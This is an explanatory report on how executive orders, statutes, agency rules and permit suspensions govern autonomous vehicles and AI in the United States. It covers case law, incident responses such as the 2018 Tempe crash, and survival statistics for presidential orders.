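# Executive orders and statutes as tools for governing autonomous vehicles and AI: speed, suspension after incidents, and survival

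## Executive orders, statutes and the powers agencies hold under them

An executive order is a written directive from a president or governor to the executive branch. It takes effect when signed, without a vote of the legislature. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and only another statute or a court can undo it. Governments have used both to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous vehicles (AVs), meaning vehicles whose automated driving system does the whole driving task. Orders are generally quicker to issue and easier to undo than statutes, but agencies do most of the day-to-day regulating.

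Choosing between executive orders and statutes is harder for AVs and AI than for most subjects because the technology changes faster than most legislatures act. The US House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill on AV safety, in the Congress of 2017–18, but the Senate did not. House members introduced a fourth version in February 2026, by which time driverless taxis were carrying passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and several other cities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Incidents require a much faster response, as when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 and the governor had to respond within days.

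### The instruments

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | President or governor | Mainly executive agencies and officials | The same official or a successor revokes it; a legislature or court can override it |
| Statute | Legislature, usually with the executive's signature | Anyone it covers, including companies and the executive | A new statute, a court ruling, or a sunset clause (a built-in expiry date) |
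| Rule, or regulation | Agency, under power from a statute, usually after public notice and comment | The companies and people it covers | Another rulemaking, a statute or a court ruling |
| Guidance | Agency | Nobody directly | The agency withdraws or replaces it |
| Voluntary agreement | Companies, often together with a government | Those who join, usually without legal penalty | A participant leaves |

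The US Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but presidents have done so since George Washington. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal force only if it draws on a power the president already holds, either from the Constitution or from Congress. Orders on domestic matters usually rely on powers granted by Congress.

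Under an order that President Kennedy signed in 1962, the Office of Management and Budget reviews a draft executive order and collects comments from the affected agencies, and Justice Department lawyers check its form and legality before the president signs it. Three rounds of comments are common. But a president faces no legal penalty for skipping this process, and some important orders have skipped it. The Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to publish proposals and invite comments, does not cover the president. An opponent will often have to wait until an agency acts on an order and then sue over that action.

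Executive orders generally govern officials and agencies, and usually affect private people only indirectly, according to a 1957 House study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001). A president who wants every driverless car to carry a particular sensor cannot order carmakers to fit one unless a statute already grants that power, but can direct the Department of Transportation to start writing a rule.

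Changing a rule in response to an executive order can take more than a year. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks and buses, proposed three rule changes on May 30, 2025 in response to a presidential order on deregulation. It issued the final versions on June 22, 2026, to take effect on July 22, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). The effective date was 418 days after the proposal, even though one of the changes only removed a requirement that commercial drivers report their own traffic violations to their home state, which by then was getting the information electronically.

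Guidance is quicker because it binds nobody. In September 2026 the Department of Transportation released a national AV strategy for the next several years. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, points out that it creates no new obligations, though it does signal to companies which rules and enforcement to expect. Guidance can also harden into law at second hand. In 2016 California's draft AV regulations included a requirement that manufacturers certify their testing against federal guidance, as a 2018 review of state law, NCHRP's *Legal Landscape*, records. (NCHRP is the National Cooperative Highway Research Program.)

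Voluntary commitments are even less binding. Since 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has invited AV developers to submit safety self-assessments, but no law requires them to. By March 2026, 33 companies had submitted assessments, and 24 of the documents were public.

### Three arrangements

There are three things to compare: executive orders, statutes, and the arrangement that matters most in practice, in which an agency acts quickly on its own judgment under a power that a legislature gave it.

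Arizona began with an executive order. In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey directed state agencies to "undertake any necessary steps to support the testing and operation" of self-driving vehicles, and set up an oversight committee in his office. The order had a legal basis in the agencies' ordinary powers over roads and licences, but the legislature had passed no law on self-driving cars, so the governor could rewrite the policy at will.

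California delegated authority over AV safety to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On September 25, 2012, the state passed a statute that required the DMV to adopt safety regulations for AVs before 2015. The DMV adopted its testing rules in May 2014, and they took effect on September 16, 2014, 721 days after the statute passed. From then on, manufacturers needed a DMV permit to test AVs on public roads. An agency that grants permits under a statute can usually restrict or suspend them without new legislation.

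A document's title does not reliably show which arrangement it belongs to. NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 is called an order, but an agency issued it and it binds private companies directly. They must report a crash if an automated system was running at any time within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA can require this because Congress gave it power to collect safety information from manufacturers. Congress sometimes delegates power directly to the president too. In April 2020 President Trump signed an executive order to keep meat plants running during the pandemic, under the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct scarce supplies for national defence.

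The remaining arrangement puts the rules in the text of the statute, which can be rigid. An office park in San Ramon, California, wanted to test two driverless shuttles, but their loop crossed a public road, where state law did not allow vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. The project waited until September 2016, when the legislature passed a bill for it that specified the test locations and required speeds under 35 miles an hour. A statute can also provide for quick approval. Under Arkansas's 2017 law on truck platooning, in which trucks follow each other closely under electronic control, an operator files a plan with the State Highway Commission and may start after 45 days if the commission has not rejected it.

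Real laws mix these approaches. California's AV statute left most of the detail to the DMV but itself required a crash recorder in every AV sold to the public. The DMV can suspend a company's permit without a legislative vote, but only because a statute gave it that power. A quick suspension in California is therefore evidence for delegation, but little evidence for or against a governor's order or detailed statutory rules.

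### Who regulates what in the United States

The division between federal and state powers over vehicles is old and fairly clear. NHTSA sets the safety standards for how manufacturers build cars, investigates defects and can require recalls. States license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, register and inspect vehicles, and regulate insurance. *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities* (Balk, 2026) lists the state requirements that an AV operator may face on top of federal ones, including permits for testing or deployment and limits on where and when the vehicle may drive. By February 2026, 43 states had enacted some AV legislation.

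A driverless taxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can generally meet existing federal standards, so its operator needs no federal exemption. (A company selling a car without them can ask NHTSA for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year.) Permission to operate therefore comes mostly from the states, which also hold most of the power to withdraw it quickly. NHTSA can also act after a crash, but its investigations generally take 4 to 18 months.

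The boundary between federal and state authority over AVs could move. Under federal law's preemption clause, once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may keep its own standard for that aspect only if the two are identical. The clause has had little effect on automated driving because NHTSA has finalized only one AV rule since it began work on them in 2018, a 2022 rule on protecting occupants in crashes. But Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the federal government is now developing requirements for how AVs behave on the road. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promises the first safety standards for "automated vehicle competency". States test driving competence when they license people, and AASHTO Journal's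 *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework* sets out state transport officials' position that states and localities should remain the "primary authorities" on the rules of the road.

Congress could move the boundary faster than NHTSA if it passed a law. The current SELF DRIVE Act would override state and local bans on autonomous passenger vehicles, but Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* rated federal AV legislation unlikely in the current session. The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill with AV provisions, cleared a House committee in May 2026 but had not become law by mid-November. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, does not intend to start over.

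AI has no comparable division of labour. As of December 2026 the United States has no general federal AI statute, although members of both chambers have introduced dozens of bills (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One bipartisan House proposal would turn existing federal AI programmes into law and preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), in late September the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

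Federal AI policy rests largely on presidential orders, older statutes written for other purposes, and voluntary agreements, while states write their own laws. The lack of a dedicated federal statute would matter most after an incident. California requires robotaxi companies to hold permits, which it can suspend. Congress has created no equivalent permit for AI models, so a federal official who wanted to stop one would need to find an older law that fits or persuade the company.

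### Adoption, suspension and survival time

**Adoption time** is the number of days from a proposal to the date the rule takes effect. Executive orders have very short adoption times, partly because their drafts stay inside the government and the public count may start on the day of signing. Delegated authority can take longer to set up, and California needed 721 days to turn its statute into working rules. Once an agency has its powers, though, it can use them quickly. NHTSA's 2025 revision of its crash-reporting order took effect 53 days after the agency issued it. The robotaxi company Zoox applied to NHTSA for an exemption on June 5, 2025 and received it on August 4.

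Unfinished proposals distort comparisons of adoption time. Of the eleven AV rulemakings that the Congressional Research Service counted in March 2026, ten had produced no final rule and so have no adoption time. An average over completed rules would therefore make rulemaking look quicker than it is. Statutes have the same problem, and their starting dates can also be ambiguous. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the SELF DRIVE Act could be counted as pending since 2017 or since February 2026. Adoption time also does not measure the quality of the rules that were adopted quickly.

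**Suspension time** is the time from an incident to an official stop. It misses cases in which a company halts its own vehicles first, and it does not distinguish a ban on one company's night-time service from a ban on all testing in the state. It can also be unfair to regulators, who may not learn the important facts until days after a crash. A short suspension time is not proof of good judgment, since an official can quickly stop the wrong company. A stop also needs meaningful penalties behind it. In January 2017, a California legislator proposed fines of up to $25,000 per vehicle per day for running AVs without a permit, when doing so was only a minor infraction.

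**Survival time** is the time from signing to revocation or replacement. An order's survival depends on the next officeholder. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order within hours of taking office in January 2025. Inertia does help orders survive, though. Wilhelm, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, quotes a White House counselor who in 2008 described a new order as one that "future presidents have to repeal or live with."

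Some orders survive only on paper because nobody revokes them or carries them out. Others are replaced by statutes that keep much of their content. Arizona's second AV order, from 2018, gave way to a statute in 2021 that codified much of the order, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. Counting that order as ended would be technically correct but misleading, so codification needs its own category.

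Rules can also stay in force too long. Many federal vehicle standards assume a human driver with a steering wheel and pedals, but some vehicles now need neither. In March 2026, NHTSA was still asking for comments on how its standards for windshield wipers and defrosters should apply to vehicles without manual controls.

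## Legal analysis: what an order can require and what its revocation undoes

### Where an order's force comes from

The Supreme Court set the main limit on executive orders in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The steelworkers' union had announced a strike during the Korean War, and President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. He could lawfully have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to order strikers back to work for eighty days. But Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains that Congress had passed the act over his veto and many people saw it as anti-labour. The steel companies sued and won. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, found that neither the Constitution nor any statute authorised the seizure, and concluded that Truman had tried to make law, which is Congress's job.

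Courts now rely more on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, a former attorney general. Undefined presidential powers bring practical advantages and grave dangers, wrote Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, and he sorted presidential actions by what Congress has done about the subject:

- **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, and courts presume the action is valid.
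- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president can use only the office's own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". Congress's silence may invite action in practice, and the result of a court case is hard to predict.
- **The action goes against what Congress has said or implied.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the action stands only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

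Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had created legal ways to take over a plant and Truman had used none of them.

Congress's silence sometimes supports a president's claim to power. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a president's power to set aside public land without a statute, partly because presidents had issued at least 252 such orders and Congress had never objected. Richards adds that Congress later replaced that power with an express and limited one. Presidents have no comparable history of regulating private software or cars by order, so a president who tried it could not rely much on long practice.

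### Governors

A governor's order likewise needs a basis in the state constitution or a state statute, and the powers these grant vary widely between states. Michigan's constitution lets the governor reorganise executive agencies by an order with the force of law, unless both houses of the legislature vote it down within 60 days of session. A president can do that only if Congress passes a law allowing it. Governors can also have less power than presidents. In most states, voters elect the attorney general separately, so a governor often cannot simply order the attorney general to sue a company.

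Governors' most direct power over private businesses comes from emergency statutes, which usually have time limits. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in October 2020 that Governor Gretchen Whitmer could not extend a pandemic emergency past April 30 without the legislature's approval. The court also struck down a 1945 emergency law that Whitmer had relied on, because it gave the governor too much of the legislature's power. Legislators wrote emergency laws for events such as floods, riots and epidemics, so a governor would have difficulty applying one to a single fatal crash.

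### What an order can do alone

At its simplest, an executive order tells agencies what to work on. Occasionally a president can also amend a regulation directly. In July 2018 President Trump amended three provisions on the hiring of administrative law judges, which he could do because a statute lets the president make rules for the civil service. An agency that writes further rules to carry out such an order generally still has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* (2018).

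Without a specific new law, an executive order usually comes closest to controlling private companies through federal purchasing. President Obama set a minimum wage for federal contractors by order in 2014, and companies that wanted the contracts had to pay it. A president could attach safety conditions to federal purchases of AI systems or driverless vehicles in the same way. But in 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred the government from contracting with employers who permanently replaced striking workers. Conditions on grants are even harder to impose by order, because the Constitution gives spending power to Congress. In 2018 another appeals court ruled against an order withholding grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement.

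A president can create a committee, but Congress can refuse to pay for it. Franklin Roosevelt's 1943 order provided for a legal examining unit in the civil service, and more than fifty years later Congress was still passing spending laws that forbade setting one up.

Presidents can also set enforcement priorities, because courts generally will not review an agency's decision not to pursue a particular case. They can tell government lawyers which cases to bring, too, as President Trump did in his December 2025 order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He could not cancel those laws himself, because preempting state law requires a federal statute or a rule made under one.

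### What needs a statute

An executive order can generally impose duties and penalties on private companies only if a statute authorises them. In the Defense Production Act, for example, Congress gave the president the power to make companies put national defence contracts ahead of other work and to allocate materials. Before using the act to control general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that there is no other way to meet defence needs.

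Trump's April 2020 order on meat plants followed those steps. He found that meat and poultry met the act's criteria, then delegated his powers over food contracts to the agriculture secretary. Congress had also set the penalties for wilful violations, a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Without the act, the order would have been little more than a request to meat companies. President Biden's 2023 AI order relied on the same act to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government.

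A president who relies on a statute for authority gets only the powers it grants. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that a 1977 emergency law did not let the president impose tariffs. The law lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports and take many other listed actions, but it never mentions tariffs or duties. Three of the six also reasoned that Congress would not delegate such an important power in ambiguous words, even in an emergency statute. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough, so the broader principle did not have a majority.

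Without a general AI statute, a president who wanted to license or ban models might turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, but it would be a poor fit. The act covers threats that come mainly from abroad, and property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, so it would not obviously reach an American company's model running in an American data centre.

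Lower courts can disagree about how much authority a statute grants. In June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. The judge called the fee a tax that Congress had not authorised, although another federal court had upheld it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026).

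Even an unlawful order can have large effects before a court stops it. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 55 days after he signed the steel order. Trump signed the first tariff order in February 2025, and importers paid tariffs for months before the Court ruled on February 20, 2026. This delay might count in favour of orders for someone who cares only about speed, but a company that expects to win in court has a reason to sue instead of complying.

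### What falls when a president revokes an order

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda at once, including the 2023 AI order. Revoking an order removes the president's instructions, but much of what agencies did under them has a separate legal basis.

| What the order led to | On the day of revocation | What it takes to remove it |
|---|---|---|
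| Instructions to agencies, including unmet deadlines | They lapse | Nothing more |
| A committee with no other legal basis | It loses its authority | Nothing more |
| Guidance | It stays | The agency withdraws it, usually without public comment |
| A proposed rule | It stays a proposal | The agency stops work on it |
| A final rule | It stays in force | A new rulemaking, an act of Congress or a court ruling |
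| Clauses in signed contracts | They generally stay | A change to the contract |
| Published standards and information that companies have shared | They remain in people's hands | Nobody can fully recall them |

The January 2025 order treated these layers differently. In it, Trump told agency heads to take immediate steps against diversity programmes (Federal Register, 2025). He told two White House officials to review everything else that agencies had done under the 78 documents and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". He also left intact the authority that statutes give to agencies.

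Contractors worried about what to do with clauses in their existing contracts. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums* (2025) advised that changes to federal purchasing rules have sometimes taken months or years to follow an order. These changes usually apply only to new contracts. So a company could still have a contractual duty months after the president revoked the order that led to it.

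How easily a new president can undo a rule depends heavily on whether it has been published. The Congressional Research Service's *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration's Regulations?* explains that a new president may be able to stop an unfinished rule immediately, but changing a final rule requires a new rulemaking. After an agency sends a finished rule to the Office of the Federal Register, publication normally takes three or four working days. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) describes a case in which the Interior Department withdrew a rule two days after the office received it, before it was published, and a federal appeals court approved.

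The first Trump administration told agencies to postpone for 60 days published rules that had not taken effect when the previous president left office, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Courts usually treat a postponement as an amendment, so an agency generally has to go through public comment first. An outgoing administration therefore has a strong incentive to finish its rules early. An agency that starts a two-year rulemaking in the last year of a presidency will probably have only a proposal when the president leaves.

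Standards and information are the hardest results of an order to undo. An agency can remove a testing method from its website and stop recommending it, but engineers who have copies can keep using it. Officials also still know what a company told them about how its model performed in safety tests. Revocation can stop future reports, which over a few years may matter more than the ones the government already has.

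### Why rescinding a rule takes notice, comment and reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act defines "rule making" as formulating, amending or repealing a rule. So an agency that wants to repeal a rule generally has to publish a proposal, take comments, answer the significant ones and publish the result, usually at least 30 days before it takes effect. A repeal that lifts a restriction can take effect sooner. The agency must also give reasons. In the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), NHTSA had required carmakers to install passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without their having to buckle up, and then rescinded the requirement. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency because it had ignored the benefits of airbags and its own earlier finding that passive restraints saved lives.

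Under the test from a 2009 case, as Bowers and Sheffner summarise it, an agency that changes a policy must have good reasons for the new one and believe it is an improvement, and the statute must permit it. The agency does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a fuller explanation if the change contradicts its earlier factual findings or upsets plans that people made in serious reliance on the old policy.

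The Supreme Court applied that test to an informal policy in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case was about Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a 2012 programme for people who had come to the United States as children without legal status. They could apply for two years' protection from deportation, which also made them eligible for work permits and some federal benefits. About 700,000 people had used the programme. In September 2017 the attorney general advised that it was unlawful, and the acting secretary of homeland security ended it the next day.

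The government argued that DACA was only a decision not to enforce the law and that courts should not review it. The Court disagreed because the programme also gave people benefits. It then found two faults in the rescission. The legal objection concerned eligibility for benefits, but the acting secretary had not considered ending the benefits while keeping the protection from deportation. She had also failed to weigh how much people relied on the programme. A later secretary offered further reasons nine months afterwards, but the Court refused to consider them because an agency must defend a decision on the grounds it gave at the time.

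The 5–4 ruling did not make DACA permanent, since the department could try again with a better explanation. But a policy that an agency had created by memo, without public comment, survived almost three years of attempts to end it. Because the president is exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the same policy in an executive order would probably have been easier to cancel. A president who wants a policy to last may do better to have an agency adopt it, even informally, than to issue it as an executive order.

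This protection has weakened in practice. An agency can skip advance notice and comment for "good cause" if the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In an April memorandum, the White House (2025) told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment where that exception allowed it, and argued that keeping such rules was clearly against the public interest. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a count in which agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31% of the final rules they issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025.

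Some of those rules may have qualified for an exception, and courts do enforce the limits. In 2026 a federal court threw out much of a Justice Department rule on immigration appeals that had been adopted without prior comment, though the government has appealed. But a repeal can take effect before any judge reviews it, and a company that stops complying for a year may never make up the lost protection.

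### Emergency suspension

Notice and comment is far too slow after a serious accident, and the law has long allowed exceptions. In an example that Hart-Curran and Kranz quote from the attorney general's 1947 manual on the Administrative Procedure Act, the aviation regulator could issue a new safety rule immediately if an accident investigation showed that the old one had to change without delay. Agencies now often do this through an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. One study that Hart-Curran and Kranz cite found that, despite the name, agencies never replaced about 60% of interim final rules since the early 1990s with a final version.

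An emergency rule covers a whole industry, so an agency that wants to stop one company is better off suspending its licence. Many states base their administrative procedure laws on a model act that a national body of state law commissioners revised in 1961. Under that act, an agency must normally warn a licence holder and give it a chance to show compliance before revoking its licence. But the agency can suspend the licence immediately, which is called summary suspension, if it finds that public health, safety or welfare "imperatively requires emergency action" and includes that finding in its order. It must then promptly start and finish the full proceedings. Arizona's law has nearly the same wording, and California's DMV also has a suspension rule specifically for AV permits.

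The Constitution also requires a hearing after the suspension. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before holding a hearing. But he could have served the whole suspension before getting a decision, and the Court held that this violated due process. A regulator that grounds a fleet of driverless cars on the first day must therefore be ready to defend the decision soon, perhaps while investigators are still examining the crash, which is a good reason to require companies to hand over crash data quickly.

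Summary suspension requires a licence to suspend. Arizona required no special permit for Uber's testing at the time of the Tempe death. Without a permit requirement, a governor can direct state agencies and write to the company, but has no permit to suspend if the company refuses to stop. Officials then have to find another law that applies or ask a court for an injunction, which requires evidence and a judge's time.

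Even in a state that requires a permit, a company may operate without one. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit, and the California DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. That worked because every car on a public road needs a registration. An AI model does not need one, and even if it did, revoking the registration would not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

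### The case for easy reversal

Some people think it is good that executive orders are easy to revoke. After the 2016 election, President Obama told NPR that if Trump wanted to reverse his rules, it was "part of the democratic process", and that this was why he told people to vote (quoted in Romano 2016). On this view, a president who wins after promising to change course should be able to do so, and an outgoing president should not be able to bind a successor without Congress. Another argument is that early rules for a new technology are often mistaken, and a president can fix a bad order quickly.

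The main objection is that a revocation may be weak evidence of what voters wanted. The January 2025 order revoked 78 documents on subjects including racial equity, drug prices, the census and AI, and hardly anyone can have voted with all of them in mind. The original orders have the same weakness, because a president can sign them without persuading a single legislator from the other party. Requiring officials to explain a reversal when they make it helps people judge it. In the DACA case, the Supreme Court linked the rule against late justifications to agencies' accountability to the public.

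Easy reversal seems right for instructions about how the government runs its own offices, where officials can adjust without much difficulty. It suits safety requirements less well, because companies have to spend money on them years in advance. A carmaker deciding now whether to design a backup sensor into its 2030 models will give little weight to an order that the next president could revoke in January 2029.

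## Models and survival statistics: why some presidential orders last

Presidents may revoke any order a predecessor issued, but they have left about three-quarters of them in place. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, traced nearly 6,500 executive orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found about 1,600 formal revocations. That survival rate should give little comfort to a carmaker planning its 2030 models, because the count includes orders that closed offices for a holiday or renamed a building, and because an order can stay in force on paper for decades after officials have stopped using it. Since 2017, political scientists have tried to work out which orders presidents revoke and why.

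### Measuring how long an order lasts

Medical researchers use survival analysis to follow patients until they die or the study ends. The same method works for orders if formal revocation counts as death. Its main advantage is that it can handle orders still in force when the records stop. An order signed in 2010 and still in force in 2013 has lasted at least three years, and a researcher who excluded it, or treated it as revoked in 2013, would underestimate how long orders last. The method estimates a hazard, here the chance that a president revokes an order in a given year if it was still in force when the year began.

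In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) applied survival analysis to orders from 1937 to 2013. Most earlier researchers had studied when presidents issue orders, and very few had studied how long the orders last. Thrower used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the hazard without assuming how the hazard changes as an order ages. Some of her variables are fixed at signing, such as whether the government was divided (one party held the presidency and the other controlled Congress), whether the order cited a recent statute, and how long it was. Others change from year to year, such as the current president, whether the government is currently divided, and the inflation rate.

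Thrower found that presidents are more likely to revoke orders signed by a president whose politics are far from their own. Orders lasted longer if they were signed under divided government, cited a statute passed within the previous year, or dealt with foreign policy. She argues that a president facing a hostile Congress writes more moderate orders to avoid retaliation, and successors have less reason to revoke a moderate order. In a later essay, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she also credits the higher quality of such orders and the wider consensus behind them. The essay mentions preliminary evidence that longer deliberation inside the executive branch may help too, from Andrew Rudalevige's research on how the White House drafts orders.

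The measure of statutory authority counts only recent statutes, so it would not count an AI order's reliance on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950. The finding therefore doesn't show that citing an older statute makes an order last.

In Lowande and Poznansky's data, an order has about an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. That chance rises by about 4.5 percentage points if the successor is from the other party, and by about 3 if the order was signed when one party held both the presidency and Congress. These effects are large relative to the baseline, but an order with both disadvantages would still usually survive the next term.

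The politics at the time of revocation also matter. Thrower's *Between Two Fires* (2023) follows 2,951 non-ceremonial orders issued between 1955 and 2013. Presidents revoked 972 of them (32.9%) and substantively amended 330 (11.2%). The share revoked is higher than Lowande and Poznansky's, partly because Thrower excluded ceremonial orders and counted some "superseded" orders as revoked. In an average year, presidents revoked about 1.1% of the orders in the data. The odds of revocation were 86% lower when the other party held Congress. For example, if the risk were 2% in a year of unified government, it would be about 0.3% under divided government.

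Unpopular presidents also revoked fewer orders. The odds of revocation fell by 83% when the share of the public disapproving of the president rose from 28% to 46%, and they were 56% lower in presidential election years. Thrower argues that revoking an order invites a fight, and presidents avoid fights they might lose. They are less cautious about amendments. Divided government had no clear effect on how often presidents amended orders, and they did so more often when Congress was less gridlocked and so better able to retaliate against a bigger change. A president who wants to weaken a safety order but fears bad publicity could amend it instead, and a study that counted only revocations would treat the order as having survived.

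New orders seem to face more risk than old ones. An 11% chance over a four-year term is nearly 3% a year, well above Thrower's annual average of 1.1% across orders of all ages. The two figures come from different samples, so the comparison is rough.

Changes of party produce the most visible revocations. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama rescinded nine of Bush's, and Donald Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. Joe Biden signed 42 orders in his first 100 days, 21 of which directly aimed to revoke Trump's actions, according to Ballotpedia's *Summary of Trump's first term executive orders on the administrative state* (2024). But most revocations since 1937 came from a president of the same party as the signer, and in about 29% of revocations, presidents revoked their own orders. Many of these must be updates that keep the same policy, so a formal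 revocation is weak evidence that a policy was reversed.

### Outcomes that a successor cannot reverse

Lowande and Poznansky's main contribution is to separate a policy from its outcome. A president can cancel a policy with a signature, but what the policy has already done may be expensive or impossible to undo. Their opening example is Trump's border wall. Biden paused construction in 2021, but miles of barrier were already standing, and stopping the work meant cancelling contracts and having government lawyers change sides in cases over land the government had taken.

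They call such outcomes immutable, which is a strong word for what they measured. An order belongs in the category if it directly does any of three things:

- It releases assets or people that the government cannot easily get back, for example by selling land or declassifying documents.
- It physically moves or alters property, as a military construction project does.
- It assigns assets or personnel to a particular purpose, for example by deploying troops or reserving land for wildlife.

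One order they discuss reserved land in Nevada for target practice. After the military bombed it, the land had few other uses, and the government later tested nuclear weapons there.

An order counts as immutable only if the order itself does something that is hard to reverse. If a president tells agencies to write regulations on buying land, the regulations may lead to purchases that are hard to reverse, but the order still counts as mutable. Orders that create task forces and advisory commissions are also mutable, because these bodies generally produce recommendations. The researchers sorted 63% of the orders automatically, by searching their titles for certain phrases, and read the rest without knowing who had signed them or when. Two coders working separately on a test sample of 200 orders agreed on 88.5% of them. About 41% of all orders were classified as immutable.

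Presidents revoked 21% of the immutable orders and 30% of the mutable ones. After controls for politics and other conditions, an immutable order was about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked in the next term. The usual political effects also looked weaker for immutable orders, a difference that is statistically clear for orders signed under unified government but uncertain for a change of party. Lowande and Poznansky suggest that a new president may want to revoke an opponent's order for the symbolic value of doing so, even when it changes nothing.

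Lack of interest does not seem to be why presidents leave orders moving government property alone. Lowande and Poznansky checked an existing rating of how significant 3,512 of the orders were, and the immutable ones tended to score higher. A stronger objection is that the immutable category is wider than its name suggests. It includes orders that raise federal pay and orders that impose sanctions, although presidents can and do lift sanctions. Some of the 9-point gap may therefore have little to do with whether anyone could reverse the outcome.

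The clearest of their case studies concerns surplus military equipment that the federal government gives to local police. In 2015 President Obama signed an order that recalled tracked armoured vehicles, bayonets and grenade launchers. Police departments gave up the recalled equipment within six months, and the Defense Department scrapped most of it because storing it was costly. In Michigan, a National Guard facility destroyed the old armoured vehicles in target practice. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the value of controlled equipment in circulation did not rise. It was about $1.17 billion at the end of Obama's presidency and $1.13 billion at the end of 2018.

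Guantánamo Bay is an example of the reverse, a policy that a president tried to end and could not. Obama ordered the prison closed within a year of taking office, when it held about 240 people. But the Bush administration had gathered little evidence that would stand up in court, and some of it came from coercive interrogation. Other countries were reluctant to take the prisoners. Congress and public opinion were also obstacles, so the legacy of the original decision was only part of the problem. Lowande and Poznansky deliberately picked cases where they expected the mechanism to appear, so the cases illustrate how it works but are weak evidence of how often it does.

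Orders that directly dispose of government assets or personnel have become much rarer. They made up a majority of executive orders until the early 1950s, but only about one in five since the Reagan years. Most of the rest start a policymaking process or change how the executive branch runs itself, and these are the orders a successor can most easily revoke.

### When an order is in force only on paper

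In 1986 President Reagan signed a single order that revoked more than 360 others. It accounts for about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. The White House called the revoked orders "obsolete or inactive", and Lowande and Poznansky note in the supplement to their study that most had long since served their purpose. The mass revocation still won press coverage as a record, and it suited a president who was campaigning against red tape.

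This is a serious problem for survival analysis. An order that had served its purpose by 1952, for example, but was revoked in the 1986 clear-out would appear to have lasted more than three decades before a Republican president revoked it. Both its apparent lifespan and the president's party would affect the estimates, even though the order had been obsolete for most of that time and its revocation involved no political disagreement. When Thrower left out the 1986 order as a check, her main effects became weaker.

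The original data also assigned 65 revocations to the wrong president, because the method worked by calendar year and presidents often take office partway through one. It missed at least 20 other revocations, probably because officials had since revised the tables it drew on. Correcting these errors left the main results much the same. But Lowande and Poznansky could make each of the main political effects positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero by changing the model's control variables. The most stable result was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

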